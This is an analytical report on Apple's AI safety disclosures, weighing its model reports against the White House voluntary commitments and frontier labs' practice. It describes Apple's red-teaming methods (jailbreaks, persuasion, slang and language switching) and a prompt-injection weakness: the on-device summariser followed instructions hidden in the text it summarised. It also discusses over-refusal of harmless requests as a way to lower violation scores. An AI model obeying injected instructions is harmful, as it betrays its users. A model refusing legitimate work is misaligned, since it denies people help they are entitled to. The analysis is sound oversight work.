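# Apple's AI Safety Disclosures and Voluntary Commitments Compared with Those of Frontier Labs

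## Apple's models, their reach, and the documents to be judged

Apple has built its own generative AI models into its operating systems since 2024. A generative model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text, images or sound and produces new material of the same kind. Apple calls its models the Apple Foundation Models (AFM) and the features that run on them Apple Intelligence. These features can rewrite an email, summarise notifications, edit a photo or answer a spoken request.

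Companies that develop such models publish documents about how safe they are, partly by choice and partly because some laws now require it. The most detailed documents come from the frontier labs, which develop the most capable general models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Apple publishes much less. In July 2024 it signed the White House commitments, eight voluntary promises on AI safety, security and trust that the Biden administration had been collecting from AI companies since 2023. Readers can therefore compare Apple's record with its own promises as well as with other companies' practices.

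### The models

The first generation centred on two language models, one with about 3 billion parameters that ran on the phone and a larger one that ran on Apple's servers (Apple, 2024). Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual rough measure of its size. Apple introduced a second pair a year later, which *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Li, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes at length. With that generation, Apple also gave outside app developers direct access to the on-device model (Apple, 2025).

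On 8 June 2026, at its annual developers' conference, Apple announced a third generation of five models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two of them run on the user's device:

- AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and replaces the earlier on-device model. It is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in every answer.
- AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but is sparse: it uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. A phone's working memory cannot hold the whole model, so Apple keeps it in slower flash storage, and a small component reads each prompt and picks which parts to load. Apple uses it for more expressive voices and more accurate dictation.

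The other three run on servers:

- AFM 3 Cloud, on Apple's own chips, is the general-purpose server model and reasons over both text and images.
- ADM 3 Cloud, also on Apple's chips, generates and edits pictures.
- AFM 3 Cloud Pro takes the hardest work, which Apple describes as complex reasoning and "agentic tool use", where a model carries out a task by operating other software. It runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

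Apple's figures don't establish how capable the largest of these models is. The company gives no parameter count for any of the three server models and no figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which several laws use as a threshold. In 2024 Apple compared its models with outside ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in 2026 it compared them only with each other and with their predecessors. Its human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the older model on 8.7 percent. Their overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10 percent higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud. That is a large gain in a year, but it doesn't show how the model compares with other companies' models. What runs on the phone can fairly be called small, but calling AFM 3 Cloud Pro small would be an assumption.

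Google's share in the work is also hard to determine. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, as telling reporters that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers", but it also reports that Apple relies on Google AI models. Both statements can be true if Google supplied a model that it sells to nobody else. The section on disclosure laws discusses who is legally responsible for a model built that way.

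Most Apple Intelligence features give the model one fixed task, whereas a general chatbot such as ChatGPT accepts almost any request. Apple explained in 2024 that its engineers leave the base model unchanged and train small add-ons, called adapters, that each fit it to a single task such as summarising messages. Users cannot ask the notification summary feature how to make a nerve agent, for example, so fixed tasks considerably reduce the opportunities for misuse.

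The contrast is weaker than it was in 2024, though. The rebuilt voice assistant, Siri AI, takes open-ended questions. Developers can also call the on-device and server models through the interface described on Apple's *Foundation Models framework* page, and they decide what their apps use the models for. Apple controls this use by contract. In its developer licence of 8 October 2025, Apple (2025) refers to Acceptable Use Requirements for the framework, and the clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* obliges developers to follow them and to maintain "reasonable guardrails".

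All three server models run inside Private Cloud Compute, a server system that, according to Apple, never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. This protects users, but it also means Apple cannot review past requests for signs of misuse. As a partial substitute, Apple (2026) says in a notice about its training data that where users opt in to sharing analytics, it may gather aggregate trends about the content that Apple Intelligence processes, without collecting any individual's content. In its usage terms, Apple reserves the right to restrict abusive, fraudulent or illegal use, but the factors it lists for identifying unreasonable use are volume, frequency, complexity, system demand and patterns of use, all of which an operator can measure without reading what users wrote.

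### How many people the models reach

In January 2026, Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices, which remains the latest official number. John Ternus, who has since become chief executive, told investors on 2 November that the total was still above 2.5 billion and at a new record, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion active devices gives Apple Services a massive audience* (2026). About one in four active smartphones worldwide is an iPhone, according to research reported in Cult of Mac's *1 in 4 smartphones active worldwide is an iPhone*.

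The 2.5 billion overstates the reach of Apple's AI several times over, because most of those devices cannot run it. Apple has published no count of the ones that can, so outside estimates have to do:

- Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, calculated that Apple had shipped over 450 million capable iPhones by the end of March 2026. The figure includes phones that have since broken or gone into drawers. It leaves out iPads, Macs and everything sold after March.
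- The bank Morgan Stanley came at the question from the other side. It estimated that more than 850 million iPhones in use cannot run even the basic features, and that more than 1.3 billion cannot run the most advanced Siri AI features, as reported in Republic World's *Over 1.3 Billion iPhones Won't Support Apple's New Siri AI Features*. The gap between those two numbers, some 450 million phones, would be the ones that run the basic features only, and the newest models come on top.

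The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but both point to something like half a billion iPhones. The number of people using Apple Intelligence is less clear. Tim Cook, then chief executive, claimed in January 2026 that a majority of users with enabled iPhones were actively using it, but iGeeksBlog pointed out that Apple did not disclose how many such iPhones there were. If Cook's claim and Counterpoint's figure are both about right, Apple Intelligence has more than 200 million active users. Nobody outside Apple can say what "actively" covers, and it might include people who merely leave notification summaries switched on.

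Which model these people get depends on their phone. In June 2026, only three existing iPhone models could run every new on-device Siri feature (Lovejoy, 2026, *Base model iPhone 18 very likely to support all Siri AI features*). The 20-billion-parameter model is therefore probably on a small minority of phones for now, and the 3-billion-parameter model on most of the rest.

The typical user also deals with Apple's server models, not just the tiny model on a phone. 9to5Mac, summarising an Apple support article in September 2026, listed the features that rely on server models: Siri AI, the main photo-editing tools, the image generator Image Playground, automations in the Shortcuts app, and developers' apps that call Private Cloud Compute. Apple's most open-ended feature thus depends on models whose size the company has not disclosed.

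### Three kinds of safety document

Safety documents differ in what they let an outsider check.

A statement of principles describes what a company values and intends to do. Such statements are easy to write, and it is nearly impossible to show that a company has violated them. For example, no test result could show that Apple had failed to follow its principle to "design with care".

A report on one model is easier to check, because the developer describes the tests it ran, the results and the model's known limits. The numbers can turn out to be wrong, and outsiders with access to the model can try similar tests themselves. The industry calls such a report a system card or model card if it comes out with the model and focuses on safety.

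In a frontier safety framework, a developer commits in advance to testing its models company-wide for certain dangerous capabilities and states what it will do if it finds them. The level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt is called a capability threshold. Without a framework, readers can learn from a model report which tests a company ran, but not which result would have stopped the release.

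Four terms come up throughout these documents. A *safety taxonomy* is a developer's list of the kinds of content or behaviour it treats as sensitive or harmful, such as hate speech or graphic violence, and it defines what counts as a failure. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to produce such failures, by attacking or misusing a model before others do. A *guardrail model* is a separate model that screens prompts or outputs and blocks harmful ones while the product is in use. *CBRN risks* are the risks that a model helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They need a different test from offensive content, because a model can give real help to someone who could not have managed alone without saying anything offensive.

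### What Apple has published, and what it has not

| Date | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple's overview of the first generation, with four Responsible AI principles | Principles; short model report |
| 29 July 2024 | Technical report on the first generation | Model report |
| June 2025 | Apple's overview of the second generation | Short model report |
| 17 July 2025, revised 27 August | Technical report on the second generation, by Li and colleagues | Model report |
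| 8 October 2025 | Apple's developer licence, referring to Acceptable Use Requirements | Contract terms |
| 1 January 2026 | Apple's summary of its training data | Legal notice |
| 8 June 2026 | Apple's overview of the third generation, restating the principles | Principles; short model report |
| Promised for summer 2026 | Technical report on the third generation | Not found by early December 2026 |
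| None | Frontier safety framework | Company-wide framework |

Apple's AI principles barely changed between 2024 and 2026. They are to empower users with intelligent tools, represent users around the world authentically, design with care, and protect privacy. Only "design with care" deals directly with misuse and harm. Apple changed its promise of precautions "at every stage of our process" to "throughout our process" and added that it would monitor its tools as well as improve them, but neither edit gives outsiders anything to measure.

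In 2024 and 2025, Apple followed its June announcement with a full technical report on its models before the end of July. In June 2026 it promised another "later this summer". The models reached the public with iOS 27, which came out in the week of 18 September, according to Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*. More than two months later there was still no sign of the report, though it may just be late. For now, Apple's most capable models, including the one it built for agentic work, have the least documentation of the three generations. The overview gives the four principles and one paragraph on the taxonomy, guardrail models and red-teaming, but no numerical safety results.

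Apple has published no frontier safety framework. Its *More Resources* page, the index to its legal notices, has entries for the European Union's AI Act and California's law on training data, but none for a policy on dangerous capabilities. The closest thing to a company-wide AI document is the training-data summary. Apple says there that it filters unsafe and profane material from web data, which is a safety measure of a kind, but the summary does not cover how the finished models behave.

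To judge this record, a reader first has to establish what Apple promised when it signed the White House commitments, how much its model reports disclose, and whether that disclosure keeps the promise. The next steps are to compare the disclosures with what frontier labs and other developers publish, and then to determine what the law requires of a company in Apple's position. The hardest question is whether putting a modest model in front of hundreds of millions of people calls for the same disclosure as building a very powerful one, or a different kind.

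## What Apple promised the White House in July 2024

On 26 July 2024 the Biden administration announced that Apple had signed the White House commitments. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), mostly lists work that federal agencies had finished under President Biden's executive order on AI, and only one sentence is about Apple.

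Sixteen companies signed the commitments, in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that followed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed alone in July 2024, weeks after it unveiled Apple Intelligence and three days before it published the technical report on its first models. Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI* quotes Ben Buchanan, then the White House's special adviser on AI, calling the signature "a natural outgrowth" of that launch.

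### The eight promises

The administration published the commitments twice, in July and September 2023. The eight headings are the same in both versions, and most of the wording below them is too. A company that signs promises the following:

1. **Red-teaming.** It will have its own staff and outside experts attack its new models. They are to pay particular attention to help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, to hacking, to what happens when a model can use tools or control physical systems, to models copying themselves, and to bias.
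2. **Sharing information.** It will set up or join a forum where companies develop common safety standards and can warn one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It will also work with governments, researchers and civil society.
3. **Protecting model weights.** Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The company will restrict access to staff who need it, watch for insider threats and store unreleased weights securely.
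4. **Rewarding outsiders who find flaws.** It will offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of unsafe behaviour, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.
5. **Marking AI-generated sound and images.** It will build in provenance, meaning watermarks or metadata that show AI made the content, and offer a tool for checking whether a given item came from its system. Content that nobody would mistake for reality is exempt, as are the default voices of AI assistants. That lets Apple off for Siri's standard voices and arguably for cartoon-style pictures.
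6. **Reporting in public.** For every significant new model it will publish a report on what the model can do, where it falls short, and which uses are and aren't appropriate. The report should include the safety evaluations, a discussion of fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies may hold back results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.
7. **Researching risks to society.** It will give priority to work on bias, discrimination and privacy, support its trust and safety teams, and protect children.
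8. **Using AI on large problems.** It will support work on things like climate change, cancer detection and cyber defence, and help the public to understand AI.

The sixth promise matters most for a study of disclosure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it is the only one under which companies promised to publish information. The first comes close, since companies are to describe their red-teaming procedures in the reports they publish under the sixth. Apple could keep its promise to protect its model weights, by contrast, without disclosing how it does so.

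Some of the promises are also harder to judge than others. A reader can check whether a company published the results of its adversarial tests, but it is less clear how much effort on privacy or protecting children would be enough. Wang and colleagues had to invent a minimum standard for the seventh promise before they could score it, and they came to doubt whether commitments worded so generally mean much.

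### Which models the promises cover

Both versions open with a scope clause that determines how much Apple promised. The clause applies "where commitments mention particular models", as five of the eight do in their detailed terms: red-teaming, weight security, bounties, provenance and public reporting. The other three commitments (sharing information, researching risks to society and working on large problems) have no such limit, so Apple made them whichever version it signed.

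The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applies its five model-related promises only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for image generation. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company" that signs. A company far behind the frontier would therefore have almost no obligations under the July version, but under the September version it would have to produce a report each time it released its most advanced model yet.

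Applied to Apple's models, the two clauses give roughly these results:

| Apple's models | July 2023 version | September 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| On-device language models, all generations | Outside | Probably outside |
| Server model of 2024 | Outside | Unclear, because Apple had announced it before signing |
| Server model of 2025 | Probably outside | Inside, assuming it beat its predecessor |
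| AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro, 2026 | Inside only if the bar stayed where it was in July 2023 | Inside |
| Image generators | Possibly inside | Inside if the comparison is with Apple's earlier image generators |

The July version is unclear because of the word "current". The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) took the threshold to be GPT-4 and noted that models no more capable than GPT-4 would be exempt, and apparently narrow-purpose systems as well. Apple's on-device model of 2024 was far below that level, and Apple did not claim that its server model was better than GPT-4 overall. But if the threshold stayed at GPT-4, Apple would eventually pass it. AFM 3 Cloud Pro may well be more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, though Apple has published no comparison that would settle this. The threshold for image generators was lower still, because DALL-E 2 dates from 2022, and Apple's first image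 generator may already have passed it.

If "current" instead means the frontier on the day of each release, the July version covers only a model that beats everything else on the market. Apple has never claimed to have such a model. On that reading, its five model-related promises would commit it to nothing for as long as it trailed the leaders.

The September version is much harder for Apple to avoid. Apple's own graders clearly preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model and rated AFM 3 Cloud Pro higher still, so Apple could hardly argue that these two models are no more powerful than their predecessor. Whether the 2024 server model is covered depends on the baseline. If a model must be more powerful than the best one Apple had when it signed, the 2024 model isn't covered, because it was the best one. If each model is compared with those before it, the 2024 model is covered, since Apple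 had produced nothing like it.

Neither version of the promise to publish test results is likely to cover the small, 3-billion-parameter model that runs on most Apple Intelligence phones. The September clause is still about a company's most powerful model, which for Apple has always run on a server. But a bug or bias in the phone model could affect more people than a flaw in any other model Apple makes.

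The September version is also less strict in places. Companies must attend to weapons, hacking and the other listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new preamble says that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role, and that how they handle risk depends on what each system can do. Apple could reasonably argue on this basis that its fixed-task features need no weapons tests, but the argument is weaker for the server models behind Siri AI.

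### Which version Apple signed

Which version of the commitments Apple signed is not public. The White House announcement described Apple as joining "the voluntary commitments" that 15 companies had made in 2023, but those companies include signatories of both versions. None of the announcement's links leads to either text.

Press reports disagree on the date of the commitments Apple joined. *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety* (Crouse, 2024) dates them to September 2023, while Engadget's *Apple agrees to stick by Biden administration's voluntary AI safeguards* dates them to July 2023. Both reporters may have been describing the programme as a whole, and neither claimed to have seen what Apple signed.

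Apple probably signed the September version. It was the newer text when Apple joined, and the administration had rewritten the scope clause just as it was bringing in companies most of which, like Apple, did not build frontier models. It would also have been strange to announce a "major" new commitment that applied to hardly any of Apple's products. But this is an inference from circumstances, and Apple could settle the question by publishing the text, as OpenAI did with the July version in *Moving AI governance forward*.

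### How long the promises last, and who enforces them

Under both versions, companies intend to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration presented them as a bridge to government action. The clause does not mention Congress or any particular country, although Engadget reported that the commitments would expire once Congress legislated. Some of the promises may already have lapsed if a state law or the European Union's AI Act is enough, but they probably still stand if only a federal law counts. It would be odd for a law that did not apply to Apple to release it from a promise.

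President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not cancel the commitments. They were never part of the order, and fifteen of the sixteen companies had signed them before Biden issued it in October 2023. However, the administration that had collected the commitments was no longer in office to ask about them.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that this wasn't "a change in substance" and that the company still followed them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic still maintains a public page on how it meets its voluntary commitments, last updated on 23 July 2026. The page's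 entry on public reporting refers to later international pledges, including those made in Seoul in 2024, but not to the White House commitments. No comparable page from Apple had been found by early December 2026.

Critics complained that nobody would enforce the commitments. On the day of the first announcement, Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, made the same complaint in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) and called for enforceable rules from Congress and regulators. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR (2023) that large, established firms like such arrangements because they can shape them to their own benefit, while newcomers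 have no say.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* notes that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under Section 5 of its founding statute, and that it has treated broken public promises as violations. A company that signed the commitments and ignored them might therefore face a case. The firm was writing about the first seven signatories. The argument looks weaker against Apple, because a deception case normally starts from something the company told the public, and in this case the White House made the announcement. The commission would also have to establish which version of the commitments Apple signed.

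### What Apple has said about disclosing its AI work

No public statement by Apple about the commitments had surfaced by early December 2026. The White House quoted nobody from the company when it announced that Apple had signed. Engadget speculated, plausibly, that Apple may have hoped to ward off regulators.

A few months earlier, however, Apple had explained its views on AI disclosure when some shareholders asked for more of it. An investment arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, submitted a proposal for the 2024 annual meeting asking Apple to publish a transparency report on its use of AI in its business operations, along with any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Apple could have left out proprietary information. The federation's concerns were mainly about work and rights: biased hiring software, layoffs, privacy, deepfakes in elections, and models trained on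 performers' voices or writers' work without consent or payment. The proposal did not ask for safety tests of particular models, so the report would have differed from the one described in the sixth White House commitment.

Apple first tried to keep the proposal off the ballot. On 3 January 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let the company do so (Reuters, *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI*, 2024). The regulator said that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" and did not try to micromanage the company, as quoted in CIO Dive.

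In its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the meeting, Apple (2024) then urged them to vote no. It gave several reasons:

- Its existing policies on human rights, privacy and inclusion already dealt with the issues raised, and its machine learning research website already gave "meaningful visibility" into its work.
- The request was far too broad. Read literally, it would take in supply chain software, building energy management and the iPhone's crash detection.
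- A report could reveal confidential plans to competitors.
- It was too early for a dedicated report, because regulators around the world were still writing the rules.

The complaint about breadth is fair. "Use of AI in its business operations" could mean almost anything at a company like Apple, and the union had not pointed to a specific product that worried it. Apple had not yet announced any of its generative features. The argument about timing is harder to reconcile with Apple's later commitments. In January it told shareholders that a report would be premature while the rules were unsettled, but in July it signed commitments meant to apply until rules arrived, including one to report publicly on significant new models.

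Shareholders rejected the proposal, but 37.53 percent of the votes were in favour, according to *Report on the use of AI at Apple Inc*, an entry in a database run by the investor network PRI. A Bloomberg report carried by Daily Maverick called the defeat decisive but noted that the vote was closer than on any other shareholder proposal at the meeting. The asset manager Candriam announced in advance that it would vote yes. It accepted that Apple's policies broadly covered the social questions, but objected that they did not deal specifically with harm from AI and that some of Apple's peers had already committed to reducing such risks. ESG Investor's *Apple AI proposal galvanises investors* quotes Stuart Riddick of abrdn, another asset manager, who was disappointed by the result but encouraged by the "notable level of support".

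A proposal at the 2025 meeting, which asked for a report on the risks of how Apple acquires and uses data for AI, did much worse, winning 11.57 percent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Ethical AI Data Acquisition and Usage at Apple Inc*. This second proposal was narrower and took for granted that Apple's conduct was unethical, so comparing the two votes is a poor way to tell whether investors had lost interest in AI disclosure or been satisfied by what Apple had published in the meantime.

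## What Apple's model reports say about safety

Apple has published numerical safety results for only the first of its three generations of models. It released them in June and July 2024, within weeks of signing the White House commitments. For the 2025 and 2026 models, it has described some of its methods and restated its four Responsible AI principles.

### The four principles, and what would break them

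"Protect privacy" is the principle of the four that would be easiest to prove Apple had broken, because it includes a factual claim. Apple says that it does not train its foundation models on users' private personal data or their interactions. A leaked training file full of iPhone users' messages would prove that false. The word "interactions" is a little vague, though. Apple uses feedback, such as a thumbs-down on a picture from its image generator, to improve its features and models, and it isn't obvious why that doesn't count as an interaction. The most likely reason is that users choose to send it.

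Under "Empower users with intelligent tools", Apple promises to build tools for specific needs and to respect how people choose to use them. Nobody could prove that Apple had failed to identify a need, but a writing tool that refused to proofread a crime novel would arguably fail to respect how someone chose to use it. Apple could measure such failures by counting how often its features refuse harmless requests, though it has published no such count.

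This principle affects the products. In the technical report on Apple's first-generation models, Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain that Apple doesn't automatically block everything it classes as sensitive, because that could conflict with respecting users' choices. A feature that serves as a tool for working on the user's own material can be more permissive than one that may generate things the user never asked for. Apple intends to block some content, such as illegal content, everywhere, and to treat anything about self-harm with special care.

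Under "Represent our users", Apple promises only to work continuously to avoid perpetuating stereotypes and systemic biases, so a biased model wouldn't break the promise as long as Apple was still working on the problem. Apple could easily promise something measurable, such as reporting how many women appear in a thousand generated images of doctors, or comparing error rates between dialects of English. The regional tests it has published instead measure whether answers sound natural to local people, such as whether a British user reads about "football" rather than "soccer".

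Under "Design with care", Apple commits to taking precautions throughout development, and to monitoring and improving its tools with the help of user feedback. If Apple broke this commitment by skipping precautions at some stage, only its internal records would show it. Apple added the word "monitor" in 2025, but it can't easily do all the monitoring this implies. Private Cloud Compute keeps no record of past requests for Apple to review, so the monitoring Apple describes depends on feedback that users submit. Users may well report a picture that offends them, but they won't report that a model helped them with a scam.

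### How Apple built and tested the 2024 models

Apple's safety taxonomy had 12 main categories and 51 subcategories in 2024. Gunter and colleagues name five entries:

- hate speech, stereotypes and slurs
- discrimination, marginalization and exclusion
- illegal activities
- adult sexual material
- graphic violence

The reports omit the rest of the list, so readers can't tell whether it covers help with weapons or hacking, for example, though both might come under illegal activities. For each feature, Apple then wrote a more specific policy, drawing on academics, AI ethicists, lawyers and trust and safety specialists from inside and outside the company.

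Apple applied these policies at several points between collecting the training data and running the finished product:

- **Web data.** Apple filtered out profanity, sexual material, spam and personal details. It deliberately avoided filtering too hard, because a model needs some knowledge of offensive material to handle it properly. A summary feature, after all, has to cope with whatever people send one another.
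- **Later training.** Once a model has learned from general text, developers train it further on example answers and human ratings. Over 10 percent of Apple's data for this stage was adversarial or concerned safety or sensitive topics. Some of it consisted of conversations labelled by type of harm, some of ratings of rival answers, and some of answers that annotators had rewritten.
- **Adapters.** Apple included safety examples when it trained adapters for particular features. For summaries, it wanted the model to withstand malicious questions hidden in a message and to avoid amplifying harmful content.
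- **Live use.** Guardrail models check both the prompt and the answer.

The 10 percent figure is a rare specific number about effort. It doesn't show how well the effort worked, and Apple doesn't give the size of the whole dataset.

Apple describes its red-teaming in more detail than anything else in the safety section. Each red-teamer received a category from the taxonomy and one or more attack methods. These included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training), persuasion techniques, and language quirks known to cause model errors, such as slang, emojis, typos and switching between languages. The red-teamer wrote a prompt meant to make the model produce content in the assigned category. If that failed, they could continue the conversation for a fixed number of turns. They then rated how harmful the final answer was, listed its categories and recorded how confident they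 were.

Apple also used automated attacks, in which language models helped find gaps, and red-teamed both individual features and the underlying models. Participation in red-teaming was voluntary, with a weekly time limit and round-the-clock health support. These protections matter because the work involves eliciting and reading vile text.

Gunter and colleagues don't disclose how many people took part in the red-teaming, how many attacks they tried or how many succeeded. They describe the red-teamers as "internal and external crowds" and don't mention any specialists in biology, chemistry or computer security. Crowd workers can recognise a slur, but few could judge whether an answer about a pathogen would help someone cause harm. The findings "can influence" decisions on whether a product is ready to ship, but Apple doesn't state what finding would delay a release.

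Gunter and colleagues acknowledge one weakness in a passage on summaries rather than under safety. The on-device model tended to follow instructions, or answer questions, that it found in the text it was supposed to summarise. This leaves it open to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. The server model did not behave this way, so Apple used it to write correct summaries of such texts and added them to the smaller model's training data. Gunter and colleagues don't report how much this helped.

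### The 2024 results

To test the finished models, Apple put together more than a thousand adversarial prompts on harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy. Human graders marked each answer as acceptable or as a violation of Apple's safety policy. Apple ran the same test on ten outside models, made by Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama), Microsoft (Phi), Mistral (Mistral and Mixtral), Databricks (DBRX) and OpenAI (GPT). These were reasonable comparisons in mid-2024 but are long out of date now.

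| Small models | Violations | Large models | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 7.5% | Apple's server model | 6.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 13.6% | GPT-3.5 | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 13.9% | Llama-3-70B | 27.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.8% | GPT-4 | 28.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 24.4% | DBRX-Instruct | 43.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.3% | Mixtral-8x22B | 47.5% |

Apple's 6.1-point lead over its nearest rival is too large to be chance. A rate of 7.5 percent measured on a thousand prompts has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. But the 1.2-point difference between Apple's two models could easily be chance.

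The on-device model's 7.5 percent violation rate comes from prompts that Apple picked for their difficulty, so it is not the share of all iPhone answers that were harmful. Apple dropped "easy" prompts that consistently drew harmless answers from different versions of the model. How many violations users meet depends on how often they write prompts like those in the test, which Apple has not published. If, purely for illustration, 200 million people each made ten requests a day and one request in 100,000 was like those in the test, the on-device rate would imply 1,500 violations a day.

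Removing the easy prompts probably counted against Apple, since it seems to have used its own models to decide which prompts were easy. But the definition of a violation favoured Apple, because graders applied Apple's policy. Apple had trained its models on material chosen to fit that policy, while the other developers had trained theirs to different rules. If GPT-4 engaged with a controversial subject that Apple wanted its own models to avoid, a grader could mark the answer as a violation even though OpenAI would have accepted it.

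The side-by-side comparisons are consistent with this. On general prompts, graders preferred GPT-4 to Apple's server model on 38.8 percent of prompts, preferred Apple's model on 29.3 percent, and rated the rest as ties. On the safety prompts, they preferred Apple's server model to every large rival, on 59.4 to 67.0 percent of prompts, and preferred the rival on 7.0 to 11.4 percent. The on-device model won on 42.9 to 70.6 percent and lost on 6.2 to 15.6 percent. Apple's models were probably both safer and better fitted to Apple's own idea of a safe answer, but these figures can't separate the two.

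A model can also achieve a low violation rate by refusing requests, since a refusal contains no harmful content or factual errors. Apple partly addressed this problem by reporting that graders found its models' answers more helpful as well as safer, but it didn't test how often the models refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

Three further gaps limit what the numbers can tell a reader:

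- Apple combined harmful content, sensitive topics and factual accuracy in one figure. A model that got the date of an election wrong and a model that encouraged self-harm could have the same score.
- The figures may not describe the product as sold. Gunter and colleagues ran their general tests on models without adapters and before compression, the process of storing a model's parameters less precisely so that it fits on a phone. They don't indicate that the safety test was different, or whether guardrail models were switched on. Guardrails should make the product safer than the test suggests, while compression could make it better or worse.
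- The test doesn't measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much an answer would help someone build a weapon.

Outsiders can't repeat the test because Apple has not released the prompts, but they have checked some of Apple's capability scores. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) compares Apple's published benchmark results with outside measurements of the server model. The model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported when each prompt included five worked examples. It came much closer to Apple's figures when the prompt had no examples but asked the model to reason step by step. The paper attributes the gap mainly to differences in setup, so it is not evidence that Apple inflated its scores. The gap does show how much scores can depend on details that developers often leave out, and safety scores are unlikely to be more stable.

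Apple also published some results for summaries, the feature most likely to handle text written by other people. In its June overview, Apple (2024) reports that the summary adapter did not amplify sensitive content in over 99 percent of "targeted adversarial examples". Apple doesn't give the number of examples, and 99 percent of a hundred would be much weaker evidence than 99 percent of ten thousand. In the same passage, Apple admits that summaries sometimes lose important nuance.

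In the technical report, Apple's graders also rated each summary on five qualities, including harmfulness and faithfulness to the original, and called it poor if it failed on any one. They judged 10.0 percent of notification summaries and 15.9 percent of message summaries to be poor. Apple's model did better than the three others tested on both, but Apple didn't separate clumsy summaries from false or harmful ones, a distinction that is important for someone who relies on a notification summary instead of opening the message.

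In June 2024, Apple wrote that, given how broad the abilities of language models are, "we understand the limitation of our safety benchmark", and said that red-teaming was continuing. It updated the overview's charts on 29 July to match the technical report, but has published no new violation rates since. Apple filed a second version of the technical report on 27 May 2026, but the publication record lists it at exactly the same size as the first, so it probably contains no new results.

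### The 2025 report

By 2025 Apple had reorganised its taxonomy into 6 categories and 58 subcategories, seven more subcategories than before. In its second technical report, Apple (2025) names three areas: slurs and hate speech or symbols, controversial and sensitive topics, and algorithmic biases and stereotypes. Without both lists of subcategories, outsiders cannot tell whether Apple now looks for more kinds of harm or only divides the old ones more finely.

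Apple tested the underlying models and every feature that used them before release. It evaluated the models using automatic grading and human evaluators from inside and outside the company. It built test sets around summarising, answering questions and brainstorming on high-risk or sensitive subjects, and compared its models with other companies'. It designed the tests for each feature around the harm that feature's users might suffer. It also considered how an ordinary quality problem could become a safety problem when the subject was sensitive. For example, a missing word is a small fault in a summary of a lunch invitation but could be serious in a summary of a message about someone's health.

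The largest addition was work on languages and regions. The 2025 models supported 16 languages, and a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Korean. Apple gave the models safety training in several languages and trained its guardrail models to catch harmful prompts in each one. It extended its test sets with machine-translated and synthetic data, which native speakers then refined. Human red-teamers looked for problems specific to each locale, meaning a language as people use it in a particular place.

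When testers find a problem that Apple can't fix until the next version of a model, the company may add the relevant words to an overrides list. A slur in a prompt might then trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the system from making a Genmoji, a custom emoji. The two responses follow the distinction Apple drew in 2024 between a tool that works on a person's own text and a feature that creates something new. A word list is quick to update, but it can flag a slur quoted in scholarly work and miss abuse that uses a misspelling.

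Apple gave outside developers an interface to the on-device model with built-in guardrails to enforce a "base level" of safety, and it published design guidance for those who needed more. Apple also cautioned that the model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". The White House commitments call for this kind of advice on appropriate use.

Apple reported no results from any of these safety tests. It doesn't give a violation rate, a comparison with another model, a success rate for red-teaming or the share of harmful prompts the guardrails caught. It evidently had at least some of these numbers, because it says it compared its models with outside ones.

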